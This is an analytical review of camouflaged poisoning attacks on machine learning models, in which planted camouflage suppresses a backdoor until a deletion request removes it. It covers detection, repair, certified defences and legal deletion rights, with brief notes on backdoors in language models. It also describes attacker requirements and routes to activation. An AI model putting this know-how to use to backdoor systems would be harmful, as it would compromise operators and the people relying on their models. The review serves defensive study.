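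Whether a backdoor counts as hidden also depends on how much abnormal behaviour the tester will accept. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this tolerance in its definition. The paper moves the attack from image classifiers to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions from a fixed record of past episodes. The poison episodes combine a trigger in the sensor readings with bad actions and inflated rewards. The camouflage episodes have the same trigger and inflated rewards, but keep the original, sensible actions.

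The system has no label to get wrong, so they measure how much the trigger reduces its total reward, as a percentage of the reward without the trigger. The attack counts as hidden only if this drop is within a tolerance that the operator sets. They tested three learning algorithms (TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL) on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. These are the drops before deletion, calculated from their published rewards:

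| Robot | TD3+BC | BCQ | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.7% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Walker2d | 4.0% | −6.2% | 12.7% |

The negative figure means the robot did slightly better with the trigger. An operator who tolerates a drop of up to 10% would reject three of the six systems, and an operator who tolerates up to 20% would reject only one. Wang and colleagues say the rewards with and without the trigger were close in five of the six cases, but "close" is a generous description of a 19.3% drop in one of them.

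The drop also depends on how often the trigger appears during the test. In these runs, the trigger appeared once per episode for at most ten steps. When it reappeared at short intervals throughout the episode, the drop before deletion was larger. Repeating the trigger can therefore reveal a backdoor that a single brief appearance would miss, but only if the tester knows the trigger.

### Detectors that would have missed the backdoor anyway

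*BadFU* includes both comparisons needed for a fair test of Neural Cleanse, which failed both. The researchers ran it on three CIFAR-10 models from federated training: one clean, one with an ordinary backdoor and one with a camouflaged backdoor. Both attacks targeted class 0.

| Model | Index for the target class | Lowest index of any class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.53 | −2.24 (class 6) | False alarm |
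| Ordinary backdoor | −0.71 | −1.39 (class 6) | Missed |
| Camouflaged backdoor | −0.12 | −1.33 (class 1) | Missed |

If the detector can't find a backdoor without camouflage, its failure to find the camouflaged one means little. The index also changed noticeably when the researchers repeated the experiment. They suggest that federated models fit their training data less closely than the centrally trained models Neural Cleanse was designed for, so a trigger's effect is subtler. The result is a reason for caution about using this detector in federated learning, not evidence that camouflage works.

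Zhao and colleagues' test with STRIP has a similar problem. In their dormant clean-label models, the entropy of triggered images largely overlapped with that of clean images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, as one would expect if the backdoor were inactive. But the overlap on CIFAR-10 remained after the deletion, when the trigger worked on 87.9% of images, so STRIP would have missed this backdoor with or without camouflage. This is probably because their trigger is a faint change specific to each image, which STRIP's blending disturbs more than it would a solid patch.

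The tests by Alam and colleagues are more convincing because the same detectors flagged the same kind of trigger at a lower camouflage ratio. Calling the backdoor "inactive" is still too strong, because at a ratio of 5, ReVeil's patch worked on 17.7% of CIFAR-10 images, well above what a clean model would produce by mistake. The detectors look for a trigger that works almost every time, so they miss one that works about once in six attempts.

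The detectors in these studies are also fairly old. Zhao and colleagues published in 2026, but the two defences they tested date from 2018 and 2019. Neural Cleanse is from 2019, and Beatrix, from 2023, is the newest detector in these tests on dormant models. There appear to be no published tests of detectors from 2025 or 2026 on camouflaged models, though a recent test could easily have been missed. Wang and colleagues mention two other detectors, MARS and TRACE, but did not test either on their attack. MARS looks for malicious participants in federated learning by measuring backdoor-related activity in individual neurons. TRACE looks for triggered inputs to object-detection models, so before the deletion it would have the same shortage of triggered inputs as STRIP.

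### Repairing the model before the deletion

An operator who can't detect a backdoor may still try to remove one as a precaution. Huang and colleagues tested three repair methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the model a little further on clean images.
- Fine-pruning first removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the rest.
- Neural attention distillation makes a fine-tuned copy of the model and trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy.

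They repaired UBA-Inf models in the dormant phase and then deleted the camouflage with an approximate method. Each cell below gives the attack success rate before deletion, after PUMA, and after first-order unlearning, in that order.

| Dataset | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.9% → 80.4% / 83.6% | 8.2% → 80.4% / 81.0% | 5.0% → 72.7% / 83.1% | 14.9% → 70.6% / 87.5% |
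| MNIST | 29.4% → 81.5% / 89.0% | 11.1% → 77.2% / 89.1% | 3.5% → 62.9% / 99.6% | 17.1% → 79.2% / 90.5% |
| GTSRB | 22.2% → 81.5% / 80.2% | 11.5% → 76.9% / 71.5% | 9.3% → 81.6% / 70.7% | 9.8% → 88.9% / 65.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.6% → 71.7% / 64.3% | 9.1% → 40.2% / 43.3% | 8.5% → 42.2% / 45.2% | 10.3% → 44.7% / 41.6% |

Every repair lowered the attack's success rate before the deletion, sometimes to 5% or less, so the repair would have appeared to work. The deletion then brought the backdoor back. On the first three datasets, repair lowered the success rate after deletion by at most 19 points, and in several cases the rate was higher than without repair. Repair helped more on Tiny-ImageNet, where it lowered the rate after deletion by 19 to 32 points, but the trigger still worked on at least 40% of images.

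Fine-tuning on clean images is unlikely to change the model's response to the trigger much, because none of those images contains it. The deletion update affects that response much more directly, through the gradients of the camouflage images.

The update may also create some of the error, as in the overshooting cases described earlier. To separate this error from the effect of a surviving backdoor, the researchers would have had to apply the same update to a repaired model trained without poison. Without that comparison, the table shows that repair didn't protect the operator, but not how much of the original backdoor survived the repair.

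Combining repair with deletion also reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 85.5% and 88.1% after both, about 90% after deletion alone, and 93% before deletion. An operator might notice the drop but blame the repair or the deletion method.

Zhao and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their own models with dormant backdoors. The attack success rate stayed low as they removed more neurons, and clean accuracy stayed high until they had removed a great many. An operator can't tell from such a model's behaviour whether pruning has removed a backdoor, because the trigger hardly worked before pruning.

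If the operator deletes the camouflage by retraining from scratch, the earlier repair has no effect. Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation change the model's parameters, which full retraining discards. The poison images are still in the training data, so the new model learns the backdoor. Huang and colleagues therefore limited this experiment to approximate deletion. Removing the poison images from the stored data would give lasting protection, because the operator would then retrain without them.

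## Detecting and repairing the attack at or after deletion

Deletion gives the operator two pieces of evidence that were unavailable while the attack was dormant. The request identifies the images the requester wants removed, and the update then produces a model in which the planted error is active.

### Testing the images in a deletion request

Zhang and colleagues designed two tests for this attack. Both use only the current model's outputs for the images in the deletion request, so the operator can run them before the update without knowing the trigger or the target class.

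The uncertainty test measures how unsure the model is about an image. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the Gini impurity is

$$1-\sum_c p_c^2.$$

A prediction with 99% on one class has an impurity of about 0.02, and a 60–40 split between two classes has an impurity of 0.48. A well-trained model should make confident predictions on its ordinary training images. Poison and camouflage pull the model in opposite directions, so its predictions on the camouflage images should be less confident.

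Zhang and colleagues scored the test by its AUROC, the chance that a random camouflage image has a higher impurity than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Before any deletions, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 for their attack on a single input and between 0.77 and 0.92 for their backdoor. It usually rose as deletions continued, because less camouflage remained to balance the poison. On MNIST, it rose from 0.84 to 0.96 after 80% of the camouflage was deleted. An attacker who spreads the deletions over many small requests therefore makes the later ones easier to catch.

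The disagreement test needs SISA's separate sub-models. It computes the standard deviation of the probabilities they give to the image's true label. All the sub-models should recognise a clean image, including those that never trained on it. With a camouflage image, the sub-model that trained on it may give the true label a high probability, while the others, which learned from different poison and camouflage, may misclassify it because of the trigger. In an invented example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for a clean image give a standard deviation of about 0.01, while 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 for a camouflage image give about 0.29.

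Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on their backdoor. With five shards, the test's average AUROC before any deletions was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the uncertainty test. Zhang's test did somewhat worse with more shards, because sub-models trained on less data also disagree more about clean images.

Both tests did worse against UBA-Inf. Huang and colleagues set the threshold of the uncertainty test so that 90% of clean requests would pass. They refused requests that failed and retrained without the images whose requests passed. The table gives attack success rates after retraining and leaves out BAMU on MNIST, where its backdoor was already active.

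| Dataset | UBA-Inf, no test | UBA-Inf, uncertainty test | BAMU, uncertainty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| MNIST | 100% | 90.2% | – |
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 86.9% | 72.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 92.3% | 81.4% | 62.2% |

The partial-deletion experiments suggest roughly how many camouflage images were deleted despite the test. On GTSRB, deleting 90% of the camouflage without any test also gave a success rate of 86.9%, so the test seems to have done no better than refusing one request in ten at random. On CIFAR-10, deleting 80% gave 70.6%, so the test probably stopped about a fifth of the camouflage images from being deleted. The test achieved even less with approximate deletion. After PUMA on CIFAR-10, UBA-Inf's success rate was 80.4% with or without the test.

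One likely reason is that the network had fitted its training data, including the camouflage, almost perfectly, which left little uncertainty to measure. Huang and colleagues' plot for CIFAR-10 covers impurities only up to about 0.0075, which means at least 99.6% confidence in one class, for both clean and camouflage images.

Results for the disagreement test varied much more between datasets. Each cell shows UBA-Inf's success rate after deletion, first without the test and then with it.

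| Dataset | Three shards | Five shards |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.98% → 92.09% | 99.94% → 90.99% |
| MNIST | 100% → 23.00% | 100% → 59.86% |
| GTSRB | 100% → 1.68% | 100% → 55.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 87.73% → 77.23% | 82.47% → 76.45% |

The test alone can't explain an attack success rate as low as 1.68% on GTSRB. Even if the operator had refused every deletion request, the model would have stayed dormant, and in the same team's three-shard runs the dormant model had a success rate of 23.3%, so something else must have differed between the runs. Huang and colleagues argue that operators in practice use more shards, which would weaken the test further. Their results support this on MNIST and GTSRB, but on the other two datasets the test had little effect with either number of shards.

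Refusing requests is also a problem because many of the people who make them have a legal right to deletion. Suppose deletion requests cover 10,000 genuine images and 200 camouflage images. At the CIFAR-10 rates above, the uncertainty test would flag about 1,000 genuine images and 40 camouflage images. As a milder option, Zhang and colleagues suggest carrying out a flagged request and then scanning the updated model for a backdoor.

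Other checks on deletion requests have little evidence to use. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that comparing the images with the training records doesn't help, because the camouflage was in the training data. Another proposal is to look for images whose gradients are unusual for their class. Huang and colleagues plotted these gradients for UBA-Inf and found the camouflage mixed in with the clean images, though they give no detection rates.

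### Scanning and repairing the updated model

Once the operator has deleted the camouflage and retrained, the model is the same as one produced by an ordinary poisoning attack. Scanners that missed the dormant backdoor should then detect it if they can detect that kind of trigger.

Huang and colleagues checked this with UBA-Inf's standard patch trigger on CIFAR-10. The table gives the target class's anomaly index, and a value below −2 raises an alarm. The last column covers PUMA and first-order unlearning and includes results for both BAMU and UBA-Inf.

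| Scanner | Dormant phase | After full retraining | After approximate deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | −0.75 | −4.82 | −5.4 to −4.1 |
| Pixel-Backdoor | −0.21 | −4.22 | −1.7 to −0.9 |
| AEVA | 0.89 | −3.22 | −1.5 to −0.6 |

After retraining, all three scanners flagged the model, with the same scores as for a backdoor that never had camouflage. After approximate deletion, only Neural Cleanse did, although UBA-Inf's trigger still worked on more than 80% of images. An operator who uses approximate deletion therefore can't rely on every scanner to detect the backdoor.

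Repair also works much better after the deletion than before it. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the retrained model on clean images, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 10.1%, and clean accuracy only from 93.5% to 91.9%. Fine-pruning and attention distillation lowered the success rate to about 8%. With PUMA, the success rate was 80.4% when fine-tuning came before the deletion and 11.6% when it came after.

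Another published trigger design resisted both the scanners and the repairs better. Some detectors also miss a fully active backdoor, as STRIP did with Zhao and colleagues' image-specific trigger. If the poison stays in the stored data, the next full retraining undoes any repair.

Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues object that scanning after every deletion takes too much computation. Neural Cleanse needs 1,000 searches to scan a model with 1,000 classes, and an operator using SISA may have to scan each sub-model separately. The extra computation matters less to an operator who retrains from scratch, which already requires a full training run, than to one who uses a quick approximate update, since the scan could take longer than the deletion. Operators could reduce the computation by collecting deletion requests and scanning once per batch, as long as they don't release the updated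 model before the scan.

Trigger scanners cannot detect targeted poisoning, even after activation. Fine-tuning might happen to correct the model's output on the target, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on backdoors.

### Comparing the model before and after deletion

An operator who keeps the old model can run it and the updated model on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Liu and colleagues list related general proposals, such as monitoring the model during the update, stopping if something looks abnormal, and rolling back afterwards. No published work appears to have tested before-and-after comparison as a defence against a camouflaged attack.

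Clean accuracy is a poor basis for the comparison because it hardly changes after retraining, and an approximate update can lower it just as much when the deleted images are harmless. Changes in the scores for individual classes could be more useful. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reconstructed a faint striped trigger from a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that links images and text. With this trigger added, both the backdoored model and the clean model labelled every picture "television", but the class whose score differed most between them was "banana", the attacker's real target.

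By analogy, the dormant model from before the deletion could serve as the clean reference, since its trigger is mostly suppressed. The operator would still need a candidate trigger, because ordinary test images wouldn't reveal the change in the model's behavior.

Comparing predictions on stored test images before and after deletion would almost certainly miss a single unknown target, because the target is unlikely to be among those images. Even if it were, retraining also changes many predictions by chance. If it changed 5% of them, a set of 10,000 images would contain about 500 changes, with nothing to distinguish the target's from the rest.

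Running both models on live inputs is more promising. In the moderation example, the platform could send every picture that the old model calls unsafe and the new one calls safe to a human reviewer. Given how the attack works, the politician's picture would be among them if the camouflage had succeeded, and the platform wouldn't need to know about it in advance. However, the platform would have to pay for two models and for the reviewers. The old model also carries the influence of data that people have asked the platform to delete, so keeping it in use or rolling back to it may defeat the purpose of deletion.

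### Removing all of a contributor's data

If the same person contributed the camouflage and the poison, the operator could respond to the deletion request by removing everything from that person and retraining. This works equally well against a backdoor and against an attack on a single unknown target, because the operator doesn't have to recognise either.

The argument follows from the definition of the attack, but none of the studies discussed above tested it as a defence. The argument assumes that the operator knows where each example came from and that the attacker used only one account. In the setting that Alam and colleagues describe, an attacker could upload the poison from one account and the camouflage from another. Images scraped from the web may have no identifiable contributor.

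Deleting the whole contribution might still leave the model poisoned if the operator uses an approximate deletion method. A cautious operator could keep the contributor's other images out of training until someone has checked them.

### Training with certified limits on poisoning

Some training methods come with a proof that a limited number of planted examples can't change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) splits the training data into many separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. A planted example affects only the model whose part contains it.

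Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by $g$ votes. An attacker who controls $k$ of the models can at worst move $k$ votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2k$. The prediction can't change as long as

$$2k < g.$$

If 600 of 1,000 models vote for one label and 250 vote for the runner-up, the lead is 350, so the prediction is safe against up to 174 planted examples. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker made them or whether camouflage hid them earlier. It ensures only that the prediction matches what clean training would have given, which may still be wrong.

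The proof applies to each input separately, so it can protect a single unknown target. The operator checks the lead in the vote for each incoming image and treats the prediction with caution if the lead is narrow. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the share of test images with such a guarantee by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB, without reducing clean accuracy.

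Protection against camouflaged attacks can only be inferred, and a large amount of poison is an obstacle. Di and colleagues left about 300 poison images in CIFAR-10 after deletion. If these fell into 300 different parts, a prediction would need a lead of more than 600 votes to be protected. With 1,000 parts, each model would train on only 50 images, and models that weak would rarely agree so strongly. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a single input used only five poison copies, so a lead of 11 votes would be enough to rule it out.

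The method can also require thousands of models, all of which must run for every prediction, and potentially thousands of times more data than a single classifier, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). The same paper mentions differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example during training but guarantees protection against only some limited kinds of poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested voting on a small-image version of ImageNet, a larger dataset than earlier evaluations had used, but did not test it against camouflaged attacks.

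SISA has a similar structure with far fewer parts, so its results give some indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues needed 300 poison points for their CIFAR-10 backdoor without sharding and 1,500 with nine shards. This increase is roughly in line with the number of shards, although they call it exponential in their summary. Sharding made the attack harder but did not stop it, and clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 78.4%.

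### Repair when only some of the poison is known

An operator who discovers an active backdoor may be able to find some of the poisoned images, for instance by reconstructing the trigger and searching the training data for it. Retraining without those images often leaves the backdoor in place. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore rejects retraining as the result that unlearning should imitate in this situation, although it is the standard for privacy deletions.

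Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improved Selective Synaptic Dampening, the method that weakens the parameters that matter most for the known poison. For each parameter $\theta_i$, the operator estimates its importance to the known poison, $I_i^{f}$, and to the training data as a whole, $I_i$. If $I_i^{f}>\alpha I_i$, the operator multiplies the parameter by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda I_i}{I_i^{f}},\,1\right),$$

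where $\lambda$ controls the amount of weakening. A lower $\alpha$ changes more parameters, which removes more of the backdoor but also does more damage.

Potion changes the importance estimate to produce fewer extreme values, so it is less likely to weaken a parameter the model needs. It also chooses $\alpha$ differently, starting gently and increasing the strength until the model assigns the attacker's label to the known poison at about 20% of the original rate. Some poison images really do belong to the target class, so reducing the rate to zero would require the model to misclassify them.

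Schoepf and colleagues measured the repaired model's accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by a model trained without poison. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the figures are averages over tests in which the operator knew between 10% and 100% of the poison.

| Test | Potion | Retraining without the known poison | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, patch | 93.7% | 40.7% | 18.2% |
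| The same, one poison image known | 68.0% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| Imagenette, patch | 97.3% | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Imagenette, faint stripes | 80.8% | 26.2% | 14.3% |
| The same, one poison image known | 23.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet, patch | 70.8% | 39.8% | 11.0% |

On the CIFAR datasets, clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 for the original dampening method, which scored 83.4%. The method worked less well on stripes, probably because they cover the whole image and are harder to separate from its normal content. On CIFAR-10, the repair took about 11 seconds, while retraining took 141.

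Schoepf and colleagues didn't test camouflaged poisoning, but after exact deletion of all the camouflage, a backdoor with mislabelled poison, such as BAMU's, should behave like the ones they repaired. Clean-label poison is a problem for their search because a properly repaired model should still agree with the poison's labels. A search that stops only when that agreement disappears would probably keep weakening the model long after the backdoor was gone.

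The method is also doubtful against attacks on a single unknown target. Schoepf and colleagues left out attacks that only swap labels, because the affected images have no common pattern for the model to forget. Poison made by gradient matching has no visible trigger either, although all of it pushes the model towards the same error. It is not known whether weakening the parameters behind some of the poison would undo the effect of the rest.

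In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) correct a model's parameters without the original training data. They compute the correction from a small set of new examples that imitate the suspected corruption, and report that it nearly eliminates backdoor triggers with little loss of accuracy. An operator who had reconstructed a trigger could make such examples without finding any of the attacker's images, but one who didn't know the attack's target would have nothing to imitate.

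Even when the operator has identified all the poison, a weak approximate unlearning method can fail to remove its effect. In the *MUBox* tests on CIFAR-10, two versions of Boundary Unlearning preserved the model's accuracy but barely reduced the poison's effect, even when given every poisoned example. Retraining is slower, but it reliably removes the attack once the operator has found all the poison.

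## What the attacker must know, contribute and be allowed to delete

Operators need these defences more if the attack is easy to carry out. The attacker must know enough about the model to make camouflage that works, get both the poison and the camouflage into the training data, and find an operator who will delete the camouflage and update the model.

### Knowledge of the model

Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and can compute gradients on a trained model. Alam and colleagues consider this white-box access (access to a model's internals) unrealistic because companies guard their models. Their example is Clearview AI, which provides facial recognition software to police and trains it on photographs scraped from the web. An outsider could realistically poison such a model only through those photographs.

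The term "white-box" slightly overstates what the attacker must know in Di and colleagues' attack, because the attacker has to finish the planted images before the victim's model exists. The attacker needs enough similar data to train surrogate models, which is still a demanding requirement if the victim's data are private.

Huang and colleagues require less of the attacker, who starts from ConvNeXt-tiny, a publicly available network pretrained on ImageNet, and has a separate set of images equal to 10% of the training data. They tested this surrogate model and two others against three victim architectures on CIFAR-10. Across the nine combinations, the attack success rate was between 16% and 28% in the dormant phase and between 75% and 90% after deletion with PUMA. Knowing the exact architecture didn't reliably help. Against one victim, a surrogate with the same architecture reached 74.8%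 after deletion, while ConvNeXt-tiny reached 80.4%. However, the attacker's images came from the same dataset as the victim's, and images collected elsewhere might work less well.

Zhao and colleagues found that their attack usually still worked when the victim's architecture or deletion method differed from the one the attacker had practised on.

Neither ReVeil nor BAMU needs a surrogate model, although Alam and colleagues leave BAMU out of their comparison with earlier attacks. But both need poison images with wrong labels, so the attacker must have some control over labelling. Without a surrogate, the attacker also can't check in advance whether the camouflage hides the trigger.

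| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Data besides the planted images | Wrong labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | Architecture and gradients | Enough similar data to train a comparable model | No, with gradient matching |
| UBA-Inf (Huang and colleagues) | None; a public network stands in | Images for the same task, equal to 10% of the training set | Depends on the trigger |
| Zhao and colleagues | Approximate architecture | Images for the same task | No |
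| ReVeil (Alam and colleagues) | None | None | Yes |

### How much data the attacker has to plant

The papers measure the attacker's contribution in different ways. Di and colleagues replace existing images, so their percentages refer to the whole training set. Alam and colleagues add images and give the poison as a share of the clean data. If that share is $p$ and the camouflage ratio is $r$, the planted share of all training data is

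$$\frac{p(1+r)}{1+p(1+r)}.$$

With a patch trigger, $p$ is 1% and $r$ is 5, so the planted images make up 5.7% of the training data. The warping trigger needs a $p$ of 10%, which raises that share to 37.5% at the same $r$. For ReVeil's other two triggers, the share is about 11% and 15%.

The next table puts the main CIFAR-10 attacks on this scale. The last column shows how many images the attacker had deleted.

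| Attack | Images planted | Share of all training data | Images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, single input | 15 | 0.03% | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, backdoor | 400 | 0.8% | 100 |
| Di and colleagues, single input | 600 | 1.2% | 300 |
| Huang and colleagues, patch | 800 | 1.6% | 200 |
| Zhao and colleagues, clean-label backdoor | 2,000 | 4% | 250 |
| Alam and colleagues, patch | 3,000 | 5.7% | 2,500 |
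| Alam and colleagues, warping | 30,000 | 37.5% | 25,000 |

The attacks that assume the least about the model don't always need the most data, as Zhang and colleagues' small budgets show.

Huang and colleagues say they normally kept the planted share below 5%, but they list several exceptions. With full retraining, the clean-label patch used 7% on CIFAR-10, and both clean-label triggers used 9% on MNIST. Against SISA with five shards, the clean-label patch used 13% on CIFAR-10.

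For a model trained on a billion images from the web, Zhao and colleagues' 4% would be 40 million planted images. The attacker would need five million of them deleted, which no ordinary user could do unnoticed.

But the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues used about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. Camouflage mainly has to offset the poison's effect, so the amount needed might not grow much with the dataset either, but nobody appears to have tested this.

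The kind of data required can also make the attack harder. In Di and colleagues' moderation example, the target is the politician's picture, which belongs to the class "unsafe", and their method makes camouflage from images in the target's class. The attacker would therefore have to supply hundreds of unsafe pictures, perhaps many more on a large platform, and the platform would have to keep them for training. A user who uploads that many is likely to lose the account before requesting any deletions.

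### Getting the operator to delete the camouflage

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that UBA-Inf can't work if the operator offers no way to remove training data from a model. They also distinguish operators who keep the original training data from those who lose access to it once training ends. Operators without that data have to use a method such as first-order unlearning, which activated the backdoor less predictably.

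Checking deletion requests against the training records won't stop the attacker, but the size of the request could be an obstacle. A request to delete 250 images might pass as routine, but ReVeil's warping trigger would require deleting 25,000, which is hard to overlook. The attacker could spread the images over many accounts, but would then have to create and maintain those accounts.

The "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, which people can have erased on certain grounds, such as withdrawal of consent. Personal data means information about an identifiable person, so CIFAR-10's images of frogs and aeroplanes would not normally qualify by themselves. An attacker relying on this right therefore needs to plant something like photographs of faces. This restriction doesn't matter if the operator lets users delete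 whatever they have uploaded.

Erasing a stored photograph also doesn't automatically oblige the operator to change a model that trained on it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the view that trained models are always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it or obtaining them through queries is insignificant, and regulators have to decide this case by case. The GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of an anonymous model. The operator of an image classifier that outputs only a label may have a good argument that the model is anonymous. If a developer processed personal data unlawfully to build a model, regulators can order the developer to erase the data or even the model.

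The UK's Information Commissioner's Office similarly says in its guidance on AI and data protection that an operator who erases training data doesn't have to erase the models built on it, unless those models contain the data or can be used to infer it. Di and colleagues, citing British guidance from 2020 and an American case from 2021, concluded only that operators may have to remove deleted data from their models.

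In the American case, the Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of keeping the photographs of users who had closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. Such an order wouldn't activate a camouflaged attack, because it destroys the model. The planted error would appear only if the company trained a replacement on data that still contained the poison but not the camouflage. Deletion rights in the US come mainly from state laws. California's law covers personal information that a business has collected from a resident, and a 2024 amendment clarified that this information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

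These rules also give operators time to respond. The GDPR normally allows one month, plus two more if requests are complex or numerous. California allows 45 days, plus one extension of the same length. An attacker who wants a picture to pass a filter in the week before an election would have to file the request months ahead and hope that the operator updates the model at the right moment. This weakens the attacker's control over timing, one of the main advantages claimed for camouflage.

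There is little public evidence that large developers update trained models in response to individual requests. Huang and colleagues cite a Google tool for deleting user data from its Analytics service, OpenAI's privacy request portal, and advice on stopping Meta from using personal data for AI training. A request form shows that a company accepts requests, but not whether it changes models it has already trained. If the company only deletes the data from storage, the camouflage keeps working until the next full training run.

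### Losing the camouflage without a request

An attacker may not need to request a deletion. Di and colleagues define the attack broadly enough to cover other situations in which the victim retrains. If an operator scrapes fresh training images from the web for each new model, the attacker could publish both the poison and the camouflage images, wait until the first model is trained, and then take the camouflage down. The next model would then train on the poison without the camouflage.

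This route avoids both the legal questions and any check on deletion requests. It works only if the operator collects the data again, because copies kept from the first round would still include the camouflage. Operators who discard data after a fixed time could create a similar opening for an attacker who submits the camouflage first and the poison later. In both cases, the timing of the error depends on the operator's schedule.

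No published experiment appears to have tested either route. Di and colleagues' scraping test comes closest, but it never removed the camouflage alone.

### Tests beyond small image classifiers

Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers trained on small research datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, one of the harder sets, Huang and colleagues' models classified only about 56% of images correctly, partly because they were trained without data augmentation. Zhao and colleagues used larger photographs but only ten classes. The main study outside image classification is the offline reinforcement-learning study described earlier, which used simulated robots.

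*BadFU* also uses image classifiers, but several participants train the model jointly. In its motivating example, a group of hospitals trains a diagnostic model, and one hospital plants a backdoor so that the model rates that hospital's X-rays, marked with a faint pattern, as low-risk. In the experiments, one of five participants was malicious and put the trigger on up to 1.7% of the combined data. The paper doesn't make clear whether this figure includes the camouflage.

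The attack worked with several approximate deletion methods designed for federated learning, though unevenly. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser raised the attack success rate to 90.8% on a ResNet-18 but only to 49.2% on a VGG-16. SIFU, which has a formal guarantee, raised it from 14.7% to 85.6%. This fits Di and colleagues' expectation that deletion methods with guarantees would activate their attack. Deleting an honest participant's data didn't activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, while the attack was dormant, the trigger still worked on about 39% of images with equal amounts of camouflage and poison, and on 27% or less with twice as much camouflage as poison.

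The attacker in this setting is unusually strong because one participant in five has far more influence than one user among millions. *BadFU* acknowledges that a larger federation would be harder to attack because honest updates would dilute the malicious ones. The server also can't inspect the images a participant asks it to delete. During training, a participant could even drop the camouflage without asking, so the deletion request matters mainly once training has ended.

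No published test on language models seems to cover the full sequence, in which an attacker plants poison and camouflage in the training data and a later deletion activates the error. Researchers have studied other ways to abuse deletion requests. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses crafted requests to alter both the reasoning and the final answers of fine-tuned models. The paper describes itself as the first work on malicious unlearning attacks against language models, but *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) lists two from 2025. In one, the attacker links common, harmless words to the unlearning process so that the model becomes less useful in general. The other makes the forgetting reversible.

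Someone attacking a language model may also have easier options than camouflage. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents an attack that requires no access to the training data or the model's internals before release, and contrasts it with attacks that depend on earlier poisoning.

An attacker could try to camouflage a backdoor in a language model by planting texts that train the model to ignore the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used similar texts to repair models that had already learned backdoors. It first continued the pretraining of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on web text containing eight triggers, each followed by a planted behaviour such as switching to German. Each backdoor took up 1% of the examples in a batch. It then used other texts to train the models to ignore the triggers. The experiment did not test whether these texts would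 suppress a backdoor if mixed with the poison from the start, or whether deleting them would bring it back.

Many existing deletion methods for language models need the requester to supply the text that the model should forget, so an attacker could supply only the camouflage and leave the poison in place. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that the requester name only a person or other subject, and that the model be used to determine what to forget. The requester then can't single out the camouflage. If the poison and camouflage concern the same subject, the update might weaken both.

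Nobody appears to have publicly reported a camouflaged poisoning attack outside a laboratory. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack would be hard to recognize afterwards. Once the operator has erased the camouflage from storage, the remaining poison looks like ordinary poisoning, and an investigator would have to connect it to a deletion request that seemed routine when it arrived.
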